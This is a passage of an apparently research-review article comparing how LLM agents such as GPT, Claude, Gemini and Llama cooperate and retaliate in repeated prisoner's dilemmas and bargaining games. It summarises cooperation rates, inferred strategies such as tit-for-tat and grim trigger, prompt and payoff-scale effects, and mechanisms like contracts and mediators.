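Cooperation also changed between model versions. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. At 35.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than the older Gemini 3 Pro. An operator who updates an agent's model may therefore unintentionally change how the agent reciprocates.

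When models bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of what was on offer, with no clear relation to how often they cooperated. But only the 16 models in the first design played each other, and none of them cooperated more than 57% of the time, so this finding doesn't cover the most cooperative Claude models.

The single trials make the frontier models' figures imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate runs from 26% to 46%. Affonso also did no large-scale tests of other ways to describe the games. The paper's trial counts are inconsistent, with 51,906 given for both designs together but 54,560 for the first alone.

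### What two averages leave out

If Claude Opus 4.6 chose its moves by these two rates alone, its policy would be a poor default. By Baklanov's formula for reactive players, two copies would cooperate in about 38% of rounds in the long run, because each would defect 7% of the time after the other cooperated and would rarely cooperate after the other defected. However, some of those defections may have been responses to something earlier in the match, which the two rates cannot show.

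They cannot separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger either, unless an opponent defects and later cooperates. Against opponents that always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat, the two rules make the same moves, and both score 100% and 0%.

A model's cooperation rates after its opponent cooperates and after it defects can suggest reciprocity where there is none. Suppose a model ignores its opponent, cooperating in every round of half its games and defecting in every round of the other half. In ten-round games against tit-for-tat, it cooperates 90% of the time after the opponent cooperates and 0% of the time after the opponent defects, because the opponent is copying the model.

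A known last round distorts the rates too. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in round ten, whatever its opponent had done. Excluding that round would raise its rate of returning cooperation from 77.5% to about 87%.

The figures are still enough to rule out some strategies for Claude Opus 4.6, including win-stay, lose-shift. Against a permanent defector, a player using that strategy cooperates every other round, so it would cooperate after a defection 16 times across single trials of the four prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only about eight times in all ten games.

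Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separately measured how a model's own last move and its partner's last move influenced its next move. Five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, and all five depended more on their own last move. Four also reciprocated to some extent, while Qwen3 235B cooperated slightly less after its partner cooperated. The researchers labelled each ten-move sequence with the closest of four standard rules, but about 95% of the sequences labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly fit any of the four. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, in games with a 99% chance of another round, models cooperate less when they can recall more of the past.

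### Asking for the whole rule

A more direct method is to present a model with each possible outcome of the last round and ask for its next move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (January 2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did this 50 times per outcome with the bidding game's payoffs. The models they tested are older than most of Affonso's. The table gives cooperation rates for four of the five.

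| Model | Both cooperated | Model alone cooperated | Model alone defected | Both defected | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat |

None of the five models played plain tit-for-tat. GPT-5's strategy fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. Four of the five never cooperated after being exploited and differed mainly in what they did after their own defections, so a two-rate measure would have obscured these differences.

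Llama 3.3 70B nearly always returned cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study but did so only 14% of the time in Affonso's games. Pal and colleagues showed it a single past round of one game and used settings that make answers nearly deterministic. Affonso averaged over ten games, showed the full history and let the answers vary more. A reciprocity profile therefore describes a model in a particular setting.

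Researchers can apply the theoretical tests when an agent's rule is complete. Of the rules in the table that don't randomise, only GPT-4o's grim trigger has a credible punishment in the bidding game. Claude Sonnet 4's Forgiver is not even a Nash equilibrium when the players discount future payoffs, because a rival gains by always undercutting it. The same is true of win-stay, lose-shift.

### Whether models adjust to payoffs and the future

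Pal and colleagues then told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. As that chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations, as theory predicts, but neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of the stated values. Llama 3.3 70B always played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium strategy in this game whenever δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2, and so at every value tested. A model that ignores δ can therefore still play an equilibrium strategy if the threshold for that strategy is low enough.

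Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same rule, with worse results. When the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, a rival that always undercuts Forgiver can expect a total of 7.3, compared with 6 from cooperating, while Forgiver gets 0.7.

The researchers also varied the cost of cooperating in a game with additive payoffs, where cooperation gave the other player 10. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from win-stay, lose-shift at low costs to versions of grim trigger at high costs. This makes sense because win-stay, lose-shift stops deterring defection once the cost exceeds half the benefit. GPT-5 moved towards constant defection, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver until the cost equalled the benefit.

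One sentence in the prompt often had a larger effect than the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected when the prompt included "Maximize your own number of points". An operator who gives an agent this ordinary-sounding goal may stop it from reciprocating at all.

Han and colleagues tested the opposite requirement, that a model should not react to a change that makes no difference. Every threshold for δ in the theory is a ratio of payoff differences, so multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not change the game. The researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The experiment produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The study first appeared in January 2026, and its later accepted version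 covers newer models.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

The rates should have differed between scales only by chance, but chance does not explain the differences for any model. The rates changed most at the small scales, where some payoffs were fractions, and often moved in opposite directions for different models. For each model, the size of the effect also varied about twofold between languages. Language may not be the only reason, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but gave instructions to maximise a reward.

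The instructions about character had inconsistent effects. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. The difference was 46 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but with larger payoffs that model cooperated 22 points more when told it was cooperative. Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every payoff scale. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who talks to the police, but this would not explain why the effect depends on the payoff scale.

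A designer therefore can't assume that a model tested with prices in thousands will follow the same rule with prices in cents. Converting payoffs to a standard scale before showing them to the model would at least remove this source of variation.

### Results from late 2026

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) tested twelve models in repeated play. People cooperate in 20–50% of rounds across prisoner's dilemma studies, but every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. Several of Affonso's models have average cooperation rates within the human range, but those averages may hide a similar split across games and opponents.

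Experiments from October and November include GPT-5.5. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, and that the rate fell to 83.0% when the group included persistent defectors. The 83.0% counts every agent's moves, so the defectors themselves may account for much of the fall, and the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 retaliates.

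*From Apology to Action* (2026) shows retaliation more clearly, in a setting where agents could apologise and offer compensation. After a counterpart exploited them, agents running Mistral's model defected next in 59 of 60 trials, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2. GPT-5.5 was thus closer to always cooperating than to tit-for-tat, whereas GPT-5 Nano, also from OpenAI, had almost always defected in Affonso's games. Some agents used the language of trust and mutual benefit to recommend defecting, so a counterpart should judge agents by their moves.

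OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than any in these experiments. The rates changed so much between earlier versions that these results are a poor guide to how the newest models reciprocate.

### Playing with people

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas between March and June 2026, most of them against GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, with an 80% chance of another round. Under these conditions, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat all have credible punishments. With the same payoffs, tit-for-tat would not have them whatever the chance of another round.

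GPT-5.2 played most like tit-for-tat. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, but once a person defected, it punished for longer than people do. If both sides follow tit-for-tat, a player whose partner has defected can expect a total of 103 points from punishing and 150 from forgiving.

People cooperated 49% of the time when they could not talk to the model. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. About 40% of participants always defected without chat, but almost nobody did with it.

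People also reciprocated differently with the model than with each other. When they could chat every round, 40% played tit-for-tat against another person, but none did against the model, and 40% cooperated with it unconditionally. Because defections were rare, some of these unconditional cooperators might have retaliated if the model had defected more often. The chats also lasted up to 120 seconds with the model but only 40 seconds with another person. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish, so people have the credibility problem too.

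### Raising cooperation between models

Exchanging messages can also make models more forgiving towards each other. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents without a set personality behaved much like grim-trigger players when they could not communicate, returning to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time. This rose to 22% when they could exchange messages. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling models how similar their decisions are to their counterpart's can also lead them to cooperate.

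Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms using the same six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The table gives the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across four games.

| Mechanism | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| None (a single round) | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's past moves | 32% |
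| The same, with the past partners' records as well | 23% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can move for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Repetition worked about equally well whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. In theory, grim trigger is credible from 50% upwards in the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the similar results don't necessarily mean that the models failed to adjust. When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned most, repetition achieved 99% of the gain.

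Reciprocity broke down when partners changed every round, even though each model could see how its new partner had treated others. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Higher-order records made cooperation slightly worse, although they should help a model tell justified punishment from exploitation, as standings do in contrite tit-for-tat. People also cooperate less when partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) cite human cooperation rates of 56% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Most of the five small, older open models they tested did not cooperate less with changing partners.

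Contracts produced the most cooperation but did not divide its gains evenly. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, though Claude's results varied widely. Such differences are possible because players can pay each other. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.
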